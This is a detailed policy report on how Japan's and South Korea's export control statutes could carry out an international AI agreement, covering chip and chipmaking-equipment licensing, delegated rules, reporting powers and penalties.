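# Using the Export Control Statutes of Japan and South Korea to Implement AI Commitments

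## What are these statutes, and what would an AI agreement ask of them?

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and South Korea's Foreign Trade Act let each government decide which goods and technologies need official permission to be exported. The Japanese statute dates from 1949 and also covers payments and foreign investment. The South Korean statute is a general trade law with a section on what it calls strategic items. Both already cover much of the hardware used for AI, and both leave the details to ministers. If governments conclude an international agreement on AI, Japan and South Korea could plausibly use these laws to carry out at least part of it without waiting for new legislation.

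### How export controls work

An export control requires an exporter to get a government licence before sending an item abroad. The responsible ministry can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The control is not itself a ban, but a ministry that refuses every application for a particular destination has in effect banned exports of the item there.

Most of the items in question are dual-use. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) gives the usual definition of dual-use items as civilian goods, software or technology that can also serve military purposes. "Technology" here includes know-how such as designs and production data, so emailing a design can count as an export.

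Governments choose which items to control in two ways. One is list control, which requires a licence to export any item that meets a published technical specification. In 2025, for example, the Japanese government proposed to list AI chips that move data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. A numerical threshold like this lets an exporter check a data sheet to see whether a chip needs a licence, but it also lets a manufacturer design a chip that falls just below the threshold.

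Catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items when the use or the user raises concern. *South Korea's Export Control System* (Lee 2013) describes the South Korean version of the time, which covered unlisted goods that a buyer might intend for a weapons of mass destruction programme. To help exporters, the authorities kept a Denial List of buyers whose names triggered a duty to inquire. They later cut the list from around 7,000 names to around 600 by following only the UN Security Council's designations, which shows how much the reach of a catch-all depends on administrative choices.

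Japan has been moving the other way. The *Interim Report of the Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy* (2024), by an advisory panel to METI, the ministry that licenses Japanese exports, said the traditional framework was at a turning point and recommended reviewing how Japan handles items outside the list. The 2025 proposals followed that recommendation and would let METI require a licence even for an unlisted export to a trusted country if it suspects that the goods will be sent on to a country under an arms embargo.

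### The regimes behind the lists

Most entries on a national control list come from one of four export control regimes, groups of supplier states that agree on common lists without a binding treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime each cover one kind of weapon. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods, so it is the one that matters for computing. South Korea joined all four between 1995 and 2001. Japan's involvement goes back further. Lee notes that it was the only Asian member of CoCom, the Cold War body that restricted exports to the Communist bloc.

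Members of Wassenaar agree on what to list, but each decides its own export licences. No member can veto another's exports, and one may approve a sale that another has refused, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Additions to the list need consensus, so any of the 42 members, including Russia, can block them. According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter on 2025 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a Russian veto blocked several additions, and a growing number of states adopted the blocked controls anyway. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the start of this practice to 2024.

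The regime still functions for less contentious items. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but mentions no change on chips. The European Union added chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to its own list in September 2026, based partly on extra commitments its member states had accepted within Wassenaar.

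Japan chaired that 2025 plenary and South Korea took over as chair for 2026, so both are active in Wassenaar. But Wassenaar looks poorly suited to an AI agreement, because Russia could block one and China, which any serious agreement would need, is not a member. Any alternative will depend on each government's power to impose controls without a regime decision.

### Statutes and the rules beneath them

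An export control statute is a law passed by parliament that typically requires exporters to hold a licence for certain items, sets the penalties, and authorises ministers to specify the items. Ministers do so through delegated rules, which need no vote in parliament. In Japan these are Cabinet Orders, made by the whole cabinet, and ministerial ordinances, in which METI sets the detailed specifications. In South Korea they are Presidential Decrees and, below them, the trade ministry's Public Notice, which contains the control list.

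Lee's account of South Korea shows the difference in pace. The trade ministry amended the Public Notice 15 times between 2004 and February 2013, at irregular intervals until 2009 and at the end of each year after that. Over roughly the same decade, Lee describes three amendments to the Act's provisions on strategic items, in 2003, 2007 and 2013. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily delegated rules can be changed, because most of the 15 amendments adopted changes that the regimes had already agreed, and few people in South Korea had a reason to oppose them. A rule that made Samsung lose a large customer would meet more opposition.

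Still, the reasons for the difference are general. A minister who changes a list does not need parliamentary time, committee approval or a majority vote. The officials who draft the rule are often the ones who understand the technology. Consultation with industry and other ministries takes some weeks but does not reopen the question of whether the government should have the power at all. The public does lose scrutiny, however, and the minister cannot go beyond the statute.

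South Korea ran into that last limit the first time it used this law to carry out an international commitment. In 1987 it signed an agreement with the United States to keep sensitive goods from Communist countries. A Presidential Decree set up an import certificate system that year, but the government did not start operating it until 1990. The agreement's main purpose was to control exports, and the government had no power to require export permits until the Act was amended in 1992. Delegation saved time only where the Act already gave the authority, and even there the government still needed the staff and the will to use it.

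### Why these two countries matter to AI hardware

The chips that train and run large AI models combine a logic processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of the working memory known as DRAM. South Korean companies make most of the memory. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of world DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and the American firm Micron 20.6%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The market for high-bandwidth memory is even more concentrated. SK hynix took 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026).

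Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix in sales of high-bandwidth memory. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein worked backwards from South Korea's regional export statistics, and for export control this method matters more than the ranking. South Korea exports the memory in large quantities, with 22% of September's exports going to Malaysia, and its statistics already track these shipments, so a licensing ministry would have a definite product to license.

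South Korea has much less weight in foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% of the world market in the second quarter, barely ahead of China's SMIC at 5.4%.

Japan's strength lies a step earlier, in the machines and materials that chip factories buy. An investment adviser quoted in 吳 (2026), *日本半導體隱形功臣*, says Tokyo Electron has over 90% of the market for coater/developers, which coat silicon wafers with a light-sensitive film called photoresist and develop the circuit pattern after exposure. One adviser's statement is thin support for an exact percentage, and he or she gives no numbers for the overwhelming share of photoresist and wafers credited to Japanese firms. However, *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026)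 also describes long-standing Japanese dominance of the materials market, worth $73.2 billion. Japan's equipment industry association expects sales of Japanese-made chip equipment to pass 6 trillion yen for the first time in fiscal 2026. TechNews' *AI 旺 日本晶片設備銷售額料首破「6 兆」、創史高* (2026) attributes this forecast largely to demand for AI servers and the memory that goes into them.

This leverage over China is shrinking. Five large Japanese equipment makers sold 1.47 trillion yen of equipment there in the year to March 2026, down 12% and the first fall on record, according to Nikkei figures in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). China's total spending on equipment barely changed. Chinese suppliers took the difference, and their share of the home market for wafer-processing machines rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. Foreign makers still hold nearly four-fifths of that market, so a Japanese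 control would hurt China, but by less each year.

### Six sample commitments

Published proposals give some idea of what an AI agreement would contain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with notes on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. They therefore propose strict measures, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development from advancing towards such systems and would monitor the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues call their numerical limits guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A real agreement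 would probably require less, but the draft articles are specific enough to compare with a statute.

Six commitments, five of them with a counterpart in that draft, cover a good part of what the two countries might have to do:

1. **License exports of AI chips above a performance threshold.** Article VI forbids any sale or transfer of AI chips that the treaty's technical body has not authorised. It presumes approval for other parties and refusal for everyone else.
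2. **License exports of chipmaking equipment.** The same article is stricter here. Even a sale between two parties needs the consent of an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China.
3. **License transfers of model weights abroad.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can copy them as a file. The draft's articles on training and chips contain no such licence.
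4. **License remote computing sold to foreign customers.** The notes to Article VI mention a ban on renting chips to customers in non-party states as a possible further step.
5. **Report where companies hold advanced chips.** Article V requires each party to register every sizeable cluster.
6. **Limit or inspect training runs at home.** Article IV bans the largest runs and puts inspectors in the room for the medium-sized ones.

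Performance thresholds are usually set in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Scher and colleagues measure cluster size in TPP, but they define AI chips by their purpose and leave the precise wording to an annex. Commitment 1 sets a numerical line, so it is narrower than their article and closer to how list controls already work.

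The article treats equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory turns out chips for many. A country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Read literally, the article would require American and Chinese consent before Tokyo Electron could ship a machine to SK hynix. It also applies to sales within a single country, which export licences don't cover.

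Commitment 3 is on the list because a leak of weights undoes much of the rest. Whoever receives the file can skip the training run and most of the chips that run would have needed. The draft treats already published weights as impossible to recall and instead limits further training of those models. It also requires parties to give the technical body copies of some models on request, so a licence rule would need an exception for those transfers. With remote computing, the customer is abroad but the chip never moves, so someone has to decide whether selling time on the chip counts as an export.

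The reporting duty in Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would have to submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

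These deadlines are the best argument for relying on delegated rules. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could tighten the training thresholds or the cluster size at once, for thirty days. Hardly any parliament legislates that fast, but a ministry that can amend a notice might keep up. The 120 days allowed for the register are about as long as Japan took in 2023 to bring its controls on chipmaking equipment from published draft into force. Legislation can take years. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for their scheme. Congress passed that law in 1998, five years after countries began to sign the convention, though much of the delay came from the Senate's slowness to ratify.

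Speed helps only where the statute gives ministers authority, and export control statutes cover things that leave the country. That includes what commitments 1 and 2 cover, at least for sales abroad, but commitments 5 and 6 concern machines that stay in data centres in Japan or South Korea. Both statutes also contain treaty clauses, which let ministers restrict trade to perform an international obligation, but no treaty with such commitments currently appears to bind either country.

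## What can Japan's ministers do under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act?

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act starts from a presumption of free trade. Article 1 allows only the minimum necessary controls, and Article 47 permits exports with as few restrictions as the Act's purpose allows. The export articles that follow give ministers wide discretion over what controls are necessary. They set out who needs permission and on what grounds, but leave the rest, including which products and countries are covered, to the cabinet and METI.

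Japan's ministers could use two sets of powers to implement an AI agreement. The security power requires only a finding that an export would endanger international peace and security. The treaty clauses exist to carry out international commitments. The security power is more useful for most purposes because it doesn't depend on a treaty and carries heavier penalties.

### Who can change which rule

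Only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can change the Act itself. The newest English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), includes amendments up to Act No. 97 of 2022. The Diet amended the Act again in June 2026, but only to tighten the screening of foreign investment in Japan, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2026). CISTEC, a Japanese centre that helps exporters comply with security trade controls, describes the changes in detail in *外為法改正* (2026) and mentions none to the export provisions.

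The next layer down consists of Cabinet Orders, with the Export Trade Control Order covering goods and the Foreign Exchange Order covering technology. The Act refers only to a specified type of goods going to a specified region, and Article 1 of the Export Trade Control Order specifies both in a table with one column for goods and another for destinations. The whole cabinet has to make a new order to add a heading to that table, change the destinations or widen a catch-all control. In 2025, it extended the catch-all controls through an amending order under Articles 25 and 48 of the Act.

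METI alone sets the technical specifications, in a ministerial ordinance under the Cabinet Order. According to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), METI could raise the number of controlled equipment categories from 10 to 33 in 2023 without a new Cabinet Order because the cabinet's table already had a heading for equipment that makes or tests semiconductor devices. Under an AI agreement, METI could likewise control any item that fits under an existing heading, so a lot depends on how broad those headings are.

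The lowest layer is METI's notices and circulars, many of which are administrative. On the day of the 2025 Cabinet Order, for example, the METI minister issued a notice that mainly updated cross-references. Some circulars matter much more, especially the one on bulk licences, which let an exporter with good internal controls make many shipments under one licence. For the equipment added to the control list in 2023, Nakagawa and colleagues note that exporters could use a general bulk licence for the United States. For China, they needed either a licence tied to a continuing relationship with one customer or a separate licence for each shipment. METI can therefore apply the same list to every country while treating allies and rivals very differently.

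Another circular lists which countries belong to the treaties that Japan enforces through trade approvals. On 13 January 2026 a METI bureau chief updated the entry for a 1996 protocol against dumping waste at sea, and the change took effect six days later. The entry specifies that China's membership covers Hong Kong but not Macau. An AI agreement that treats parties and non-parties differently would need a similar list, and METI evidently could keep one up to date.

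The government can also change which exports it licenses without changing any rule. It did this for decades through its arms export policy, which a Cabinet Legislation Bureau text describes as a standard for how the minister uses the licensing power under the Act. The policy ruled out licences for the Communist bloc, countries under a UN arms embargo and countries involved in conflicts, and called for restraint in exports to all others. In practice, it amounted to a ban on arms exports to all destinations, with case-by-case exceptions. A 2014 cabinet decision replaced it with a more permissive policy.

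This flexibility makes the system complex for exporters. METI's advisory panel acknowledged industry's demand for a simpler system in 2024, as CISTEC noted a year later when it called for one again. For example, according to METI's slides, a package from late 2025 changed orders, ordinances and circulars together, with three different starting dates, and covered subjects as different as emerging technologies and the ammunition that foreign athletes obtain for shooting competitions in Japan.

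### Consultation

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 requires the government to publish drafts of Cabinet Orders and ministerial ordinances and to accept comments from anyone for at least 30 days. It then has to consider the comments and publish the results. It can shorten the period if it gives reasons, or skip the procedure if the public interest requires the rule too urgently to wait for comments.

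METI took comments on the 2023 ordinance for 30 days, from 31 March to 29 April. In 2024 it published a draft package on 6 September and the results on 30 October, according to CISTEC (2025). One part took effect immediately and the rest on 30 December.

The comments at least oblige METI to explain how it reads its own rules. In 2021 it answered 99 comments from CISTEC's committees on two topics alone, exporter standards and technology transfers inside Japan. CISTEC (2021) reproduces the replies, including one in which METI confirmed that an "end user" is in principle whoever consumes or processes the goods.

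An exporter has fewer rights once the rule is in force. Article 55-13 exempts licences under the security power from two other chapters of the Administrative Procedure Act, so METI has no duty under those chapters to publish its criteria, set a normal processing time or give reasons for a refusal. The exporter can still request an administrative review, which includes a public hearing. The exemption doesn't mention approvals under the treaty clauses, so exporters appear to keep the ordinary protections for those approvals.

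Under Article 69-3, METI can ask the foreign minister and other agencies for information and opinions, and they can offer opinions without being asked if they see a particular need. The article gives them no veto, but any minister can in effect veto a Cabinet Order because Japanese cabinets decide unanimously.

A delegated rule can still be slow. METI's panel published its recommendations on catch-all controls on 24 April 2024. The cabinet's order followed on 9 April 2025, and most of it took effect on 9 October, according to METI's summary. The 2026 amendment of the Act took less time to get from report to promulgation. CISTEC dates the advisory council's report to 7 January, the bill to 17 March and promulgation to 5 June, although the government then has up to a year to bring most of the amendment into force.

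So the Diet can be quick when it wants to be, and ministries can be slow.

### The security power

Article 48(1) requires anyone who exports specified goods to a specified region to get METI's permission. The cabinet may specify goods and regions if it finds that the exports would "interfere with the maintenance of international peace and security". No treaty, export control regime decision or UN resolution has to support this finding. CISTEC's plain-language guide to the Act, *超訳 外為法* (2025), says the list covers goods that Japan controls because of the regimes or cooperation with allies and like-minded countries.

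Article 48(2) lets the minister, under a Cabinet Order, extend the licence requirement to the same goods bound for other regions if necessary to make the main control work. Japan now uses this power against diversion through trusted countries, of which there were 27 in June 2025, including South Korea. The 2025 proposal on shipments of unlisted goods to these countries took effect that October. METI applies it by notifying the exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence.

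According to the CISTEC guide, when an exporter applies, METI considers whether the goods are likely to reach the stated user, whether that user will actually use them, whether the use could endanger peace and security, and whether the user will look after them properly. These criteria are well suited to preventing weapons proliferation but less suited to stopping an honest buyer from training too large a model, although METI could argue that such training is itself a use that endangers peace and security.

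For technology the equivalent is Article 25, which works through four connected paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 1** requires a licence for a transaction that provides specified technology in a specified country. It also applies when a resident of Japan provides the technology to a non-resident from such a country, even if both are in Tokyo.
- **Paragraph 2** lets METI extend the requirement to other countries.
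- **Paragraph 3** covers taking or sending the technology out of Japan, on a storage device or over a network, in connection with such a transaction. An exporter may need this licence before it has settled who the recipient will be.
- **Paragraph 4** covers brokering, where a resident arranges for goods to move from one foreign country to another.

Specified technology means technology for designing, manufacturing or using specified goods. Because this definition ties the technology controls to goods, it is uncertain whether the controls cover model weights or cloud services.

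Under the rule on transfers inside Japan, a foreign visitor who has been in the country for less than six months generally counts as a non-resident. METI also treats some residents as non-residents, including people under the control of a foreign government or bound by an employment contract with a foreign company. A Japanese company may therefore need a licence to share controlled know-how even with one of its own employees.

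The controls are currently weakest on brokering. All brokering of arms requires a licence. Brokering of other goods requires one only when the goods move between countries outside the trusted group and the broker either knows of a use in weapons of mass destruction or has received a notice from METI. A Japanese trading house that arranged a sale of AI chips from one foreign country to another would therefore usually not need a licence. The cabinet could change this without the Diet, because paragraph 4 lets a Cabinet Order specify which transactions are covered.

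### The treaty clauses

Article 48(3) lets METI require approval for exports of particular goods, exports to particular places or exports through particular kinds of transaction. Article 52 allows the same for imports. Using either power requires a Cabinet Order. The permitted grounds include performing Japan's obligations under "a treaty or other international agreement that it has concluded", contributing to international efforts towards peace, and the sound development of foreign trade and the economy.

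Since the government doesn't have to find that the goods are dangerous, these clauses could cover things that would look odd on a security list, such as ordinary memory chips or cooling equipment for data centres. Article 52 also covers imports, which the security power does not. If an AI agreement prohibited its parties from buying chips made outside the system, Japan could enforce the rule at its own border.

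Article 25(6) is the counterpart for services, which the Act defines broadly as transactions that provide labour or a benefit. The minister must find that unrestricted transactions would hinder a treaty obligation or Japan's contribution to peace efforts, and that this would make the Act's purpose hard to achieve. The paragraph applies only to residents dealing with non-residents and excludes transactions in specified technology. It also covers brokering that paragraph 4 leaves out, which gives the minister another way to regulate the trading house.

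Japan has often used these clauses, mostly for sanctions. Article 2 of the Export Trade Control Order contains the approval requirement and refers to separate tables of goods, including one for North Korea. According to the CISTEC guide, another table lists the dual-use and luxury goods that Japan stopped exporting to Russia. Japan also uses the clauses to support environmental treaties, such as the one on dumping waste.

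The treaty ground in Article 48(3) would avoid a Diet vote on implementing legislation, but not the vote on the treaty itself. Under Japan's constitution, the government needs the Diet's approval to conclude a treaty, although it can conclude some lesser agreements by itself. A full AI treaty would need that approval.

The treaty wording probably doesn't cover commitments that are only political. "Obligations" and "concluded" both suggest a binding agreement, and the Japanese phrase behind "international agreement" (*kokusai yakusoku*) normally means one that is binding under international law. Practice also supports this reading. CISTEC connects the treaty wording with sanctions under Security Council resolutions, which are binding, and places the sanctions that Japan coordinates with Western countries under "international efforts" instead. Global Sanctions, a reference site, divides Japan's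 sanctions in a broadly similar way. No published government statement appears to settle the question, so a cabinet could try a wider reading.

Japan could still implement a non-binding agreement in two other ways. One is through the wording on peace efforts, which plausibly covers an agreement to prevent AI-enabled weapons or a loss of control over AI, and less plausibly one about market share. The other is through the security power, which Japan already uses to implement informal arrangements. CoCom was only a gentlemen's agreement, and the later regimes are also informal, as Yamamoto's slides on the Toshiba Machine affair explain. Japan therefore has little need of a treaty to control exports of chips and equipment. Controls on imports and ordinary services would depend on the wording about peace efforts.

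### Acting alone and acting at once

Article 10 lets Japan act without a treaty or partners. If action is particularly necessary for Japan's own peace and security, the cabinet can decide to use the powers in the treaty clauses, along with the Act's controls on payments and investment. Japan's complete ban on trade with North Korea is based on this article.

The government can act before the Diet approves its measures, but it has to submit them for approval within 20 days of taking them, or at the start of the next session if the Diet is not sitting. If the Diet votes to disapprove, the government has to end the measures promptly. The article sets no deadline for the vote and no rule for what happens if the Diet never holds one, so a divided Diet might leave the measures in place.

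Under Article 51, the METI minister can stop shipments of named items or to named destinations for up to one month if he or she sees a particularly urgent need. The minister must follow METI's own ordinance but needs no Cabinet Order or vote in the Diet. The one-month limit happens to match the 30-day emergency limits in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. In Japan, a month would be just long enough for a public consultation on a permanent rule. Article 51 has no provision for renewal, and it covers only goods, so it would not prevent anyone from sending a file abroad.

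### Reports, conditions and inspections

Article 55-8 lets the competent minister, under a Cabinet Order, demand reports from anyone involved in a transaction or action covered by the Act, and from related persons. This power matters because a licence requirement is of limited use if the ministry can't find out what companies are doing.

Since the end of 2024, METI has used this power to make companies report before they sign certain contracts that would transfer any of 15 important technologies abroad, for instance by investing in a foreign company or outsourcing production. The technologies are not on the control list and include ways of making ceramic capacitors, radio filters and the raw material for carbon fibre. CISTEC notes that METI added batteries and some other items in June 2025 and planned to add displays and endoscopes in January 2026. Reporting lets METI talk to the company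 before the technology leaves Japan, without having to justify a licence requirement.

METI could extend the scheme to AI technologies by changing a notice. A register of chips in Japanese data centres would be harder to set up, because a company that only runs its own computers is not obviously engaged in a transaction or action that the Act covers. METI might be able to use the import of the chips as the legal basis, but Article 55-8 lets it demand reports only as far as the Act's purpose requires.

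Article 55-10 requires METI to set standards for companies that export regularly. Those that deal in listed items must put a senior representative in charge, check each item against the list, and verify who will use it and for what. If a company doesn't meet the standards, METI can advise it, then issue a recommendation, and finally an order.

Licence conditions are the closest thing in the Act to verification abroad. Article 67 lets the minister attach them if they are the minimum necessary. According to the CISTEC guide, METI already requires some exporters to report where they have installed a machine and how the customer is using it, or requires the customer to get consent before reselling it. It also sets conditions on transporting high-performance computers to countries outside the trusted group. Similar conditions on AI chips could require regular reports on the chips' location.

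The choice of legal basis determines the penalty for breaking an export condition. Breaking a condition on a licence under Article 48(1), the security power, is a crime with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. Breaking the same condition on an approval under the treaty clause leads to a civil fine of at most 100,000 yen, though METI might also ban the offender from exporting for up to a year. An agreement that relies on tracking exported chips would therefore do better under the security power.

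Article 68 lets ministry officials enter the offices, factories and other premises of anyone who has carried out a transaction under the Act, inspect documents and objects, and ask questions. It does not authorise foreign inspectors, whom the draft by Scher and colleagues would require. The Act lets ministers share information with foreign authorities that screen investments, but that provision does not cover export controls. Japan would therefore need another legal basis to give companies' confidential reports to an international body, unless the companies agreed.

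### From a specification to a prison sentence

Suppose several governments agree to control machines that bond memory chips into stacks more accurately than some limit. A Japanese company makes such a machine and sells it for 2 billion yen.

METI first checks the cabinet's table. The heading for semiconductor manufacturing equipment covers the machine, so METI only has to draft a new specification for its ordinance. It publishes the draft, takes comments for 30 days, issues the final text and sets a starting date. It also amends the circular on bulk licences to decide which destinations get easier treatment. The Diet set the penalty long ago and the cabinet wrote the heading, but METI chose the number in the specification that determines whether selling the machine without a licence is a crime. Whether a parliament may delegate that much is a constitutional question.

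The company's compliance staff compare the machine with the new specification, find that it exceeds the limit and apply for a licence. METI may grant it, perhaps on condition that the company reports where the customer installs the machine. If METI refuses, the company can request a review.

Now suppose that the company doesn't apply, describes the machine as a less accurate model and ships it. The export is complete once the machine is on board the ship or aircraft, and even an attempt is punishable. METI can demand reports and inspect the company's offices, but Article 68 does not allow it to use inspections as a criminal investigation, which is a matter for police and prosecutors. The maximum penalties depend on which power the government used:

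| Offence | Prison | Fine for an individual | Fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting listed goods, or providing listed technology, without a licence (Articles 48(1), 25(1)) | 7 years | ¥20 million or 5 times the value | ¥700 million or 5 times the value |
| The same, for items closely tied to weapons of mass destruction | 10 years | ¥30 million or 5 times the value | ¥1 billion or 5 times the value |
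| Exporting or importing goods without approval under the treaty clauses (Articles 48(3), 52) | 5 years | ¥10 million or 5 times the value | ¥500 million or 5 times the value |
| Providing services without permission under the treaty clause (Article 25(6)) | 3 years | ¥1 million or 3 times the value | ¥1 million or 3 times the value |
| Shipping goods during an emergency suspension (Article 51) | 3 years | ¥1 million or 3 times the value | ¥1 million or 3 times the value |
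| Failing to report, or obstructing an inspection (Articles 55-8, 68) | 6 months | ¥500,000 | ¥500,000 |

Where the table gives two amounts, the higher one is the limit. The responsible manager faces up to seven years in prison. The maximum fine for both the manager and the company is 10 billion yen, five times the price of the machine. For companies, five times the price exceeds the fixed amount of 700 million yen once a shipment is worth more than 140 million yen.

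Prosecutors have brought such cases. Toshiba Machine falsely described nine-axis machine tools so it could export them to the Soviet Union. The Tokyo District Court decided the case in March 1988 under earlier versions of Articles 25 and 48(1), according to *The export and provision of machine parts and technology*.

A company that depends on foreign sales may have more to fear from Article 53, which lets METI ban it from exporting for up to three years. METI can impose the ban without a conviction and, according to the CISTEC guide, for mere negligence, even after prosecutors have dropped the case. The ban has no limitation period, whereas prosecutors have five years to charge an ordinary unlicensed export and seven for one connected with weapons of mass destruction.

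## What can South Korea's ministers do under the Foreign Trade Act?

South Korea's trade minister can change more of the control list alone than METI can. METI sets specifications under headings that Japan's cabinet has approved, but the South Korean minister issues the whole list, headings included, as a Public Notice. However, the Foreign Trade Act lets the minister list a product only in line with an international export control regime or, since 2024, with comparable cooperation between governments. Japan's cabinet needs only to judge that exporting the product would endanger peace and security. The South Korean minister's power to implement an AI agreement through the list therefore depends largely on whether the agreement would count as comparable cooperation.

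### Act, Decree and Notice

Only the National Assembly can change the Act. An English text, the Republic of Korea's *Foreign Trade Act* (2016), includes amendments up to January 2016. Like the Japanese statute, the Act starts from the principle of free trade. Article 10 liberalises exports and imports, and Article 3 requires the government to keep trade restrictions to the minimum necessary.

The Assembly amended the provisions on strategic items in January 2024. According to 김 and 류, the new version took effect on 21 August that year. The amendment apparently moved some provisions. The rules on situational permits were in Article 19(3) in 2016, but a legal guide, Chambers' *International Trade 2026* (2025), refers to Article 19-3. Other article numbers from the 2016 text may also be out of date.

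The president amended the Presidential Decree in October 2024, seven weeks after the new Act took effect. The amended version (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, 2024) has articles on the export control regimes, technology transfers, each kind of permit and an interagency council on strategic items.

The Republic of Korea's *Enforcement Decree of the Foreign Trade Act* (2017) also defines exporting to include sending "intangible goods in an electronic form" over a network from a resident to a non-resident. These goods include software and any digital data that the minister specifies by public announcement. The minister can therefore extend part of the Act's reach without amending the Act or the Decree.

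Article 19(1) requires the minister to consult the heads of the relevant agencies before issuing the control list in the Public Notice, but the minister does not need their consent. Annex 2 of the Notice covers dual-use items and Annex 3 covers munitions. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025*, a second notice on special trade measures contains most of the remaining controls.

A single amendment to the Notice can cover many kinds of goods. In July 2026 the trade ministry published a draft that would renumber the headings for chips and chipmaking equipment and add several types of deposition machine. It would also list peptide synthesizers, columns for separating hydrogen isotopes, and equipment for suborbital vehicles.

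South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act normally requires at least 20 days for comments on a notice like this one, or 10 if the matter is urgent, and at least 40 days for a Presidential Decree. In 2026 the ministry gave more than the 20-day minimum. It accepted comments from 13 July to 12 August and planned to bring the changes into force on 1 September, 50 days after publishing them, according to the law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). In 2019 it took only 35 days to go from inviting comments to enforcing an amendment, going by the dates in CISTEC's *韓国におけるホワイト国からの日本除外措置の施行について（ver.2）* (2019).

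### Would an AI agreement count as a regime?

Under the 2016 wording of Article 19(1), the minister lists items "in accordance with the principles of the international export control system". The Presidential Decree names the regimes that make up this system. Because the wording refers to "principles", the minister does not have to copy the regimes' lists entry by entry. In practice the ministry has stayed close to those lists, and Chambers notes that it often cites the regimes as its reason for amending the Notice.

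Even under that wording, the president could probably have added an AI treaty by amending the Decree. The control list already draws on two disarmament treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, as well as the four supplier groups. A treaty that required its parties to license chip exports would look more like an export control system than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no control list. The counter-argument is that both conventions deal with weapons, while an AI treaty might be mostly about accidents.

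An informal understanding among a few allies would have been harder to fit under the Act, and this became a practical problem once Russia started blocking additions to the Wassenaar list. The 2024 amendment was broad enough to deal with this problem. The minister can now also list items under "multilateral export control cooperation equivalent thereto", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeollyakmuljam Gwalliwon → Muyeok Anbo Gwalliwon' Change... Expansion of Functions Including Policy Establishment*.

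The ministry has since listed items beyond those the regimes cover. BKL describes the 2026 draft as aligning the list with the regimes "and comparable multilateral cooperation". The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers* reports that an earlier draft, from December 2024, covered 21 advanced technologies and items, including quantum computers and 3D printing.

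It is less clear whether the Decree has to name each form of cooperation. The Korean heading of its Article 32 now adds "등" ("and others") after "export control regimes", though the official English heading omits it. If the Decree must name each form, the president could add an AI agreement after a 40-day consultation. If not, the minister could act through the Notice alone. Neither route needs a vote in the Assembly.

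The amended clause still has limits:

- **It requires multilateral cooperation.** A deal between South Korea and the United States alone would probably not qualify. An arrangement that also included Japan and the Netherlands probably would.
- **The cooperation has to concern export controls.** The chip and equipment articles of an AI agreement would meet this test. A promise to limit training runs at home would not.
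- **It has to be "equivalent" to the regimes.** This is the vaguest condition, but it can hardly require a binding agreement, since Wassenaar itself isn't binding.

The minister cannot list an item simply because South Korea considers it dangerous. Two other statutes partly fill this gap for know-how by letting the minister designate "national core technologies" and "strategic technologies" on grounds such as national security and economic importance, without reference to a regime. According to Chambers, the first group already includes 11 categories of semiconductor technology and the second includes 8. These statutes restrict exports of the technology rather than of the products made with it, so under them Samsung would need approval to transfer a memory process abroad but not to sell the memory.

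### Permits and transfers to foreigners

Anyone exporting a strategic item needs a permit under Article 19(2). The licensing authority decides by applying the Decree's criteria on peace and national security. The required documents and review time depend on the destination. In 2019 the ministry required three documents for an individual permit to export to its most trusted group of countries and reviewed the application within 5 days. For a second group, which it created that year and moved Japan into, it required five documents and allowed itself 15 days, according to a ministry announcement that CISTEC published in Japanese.

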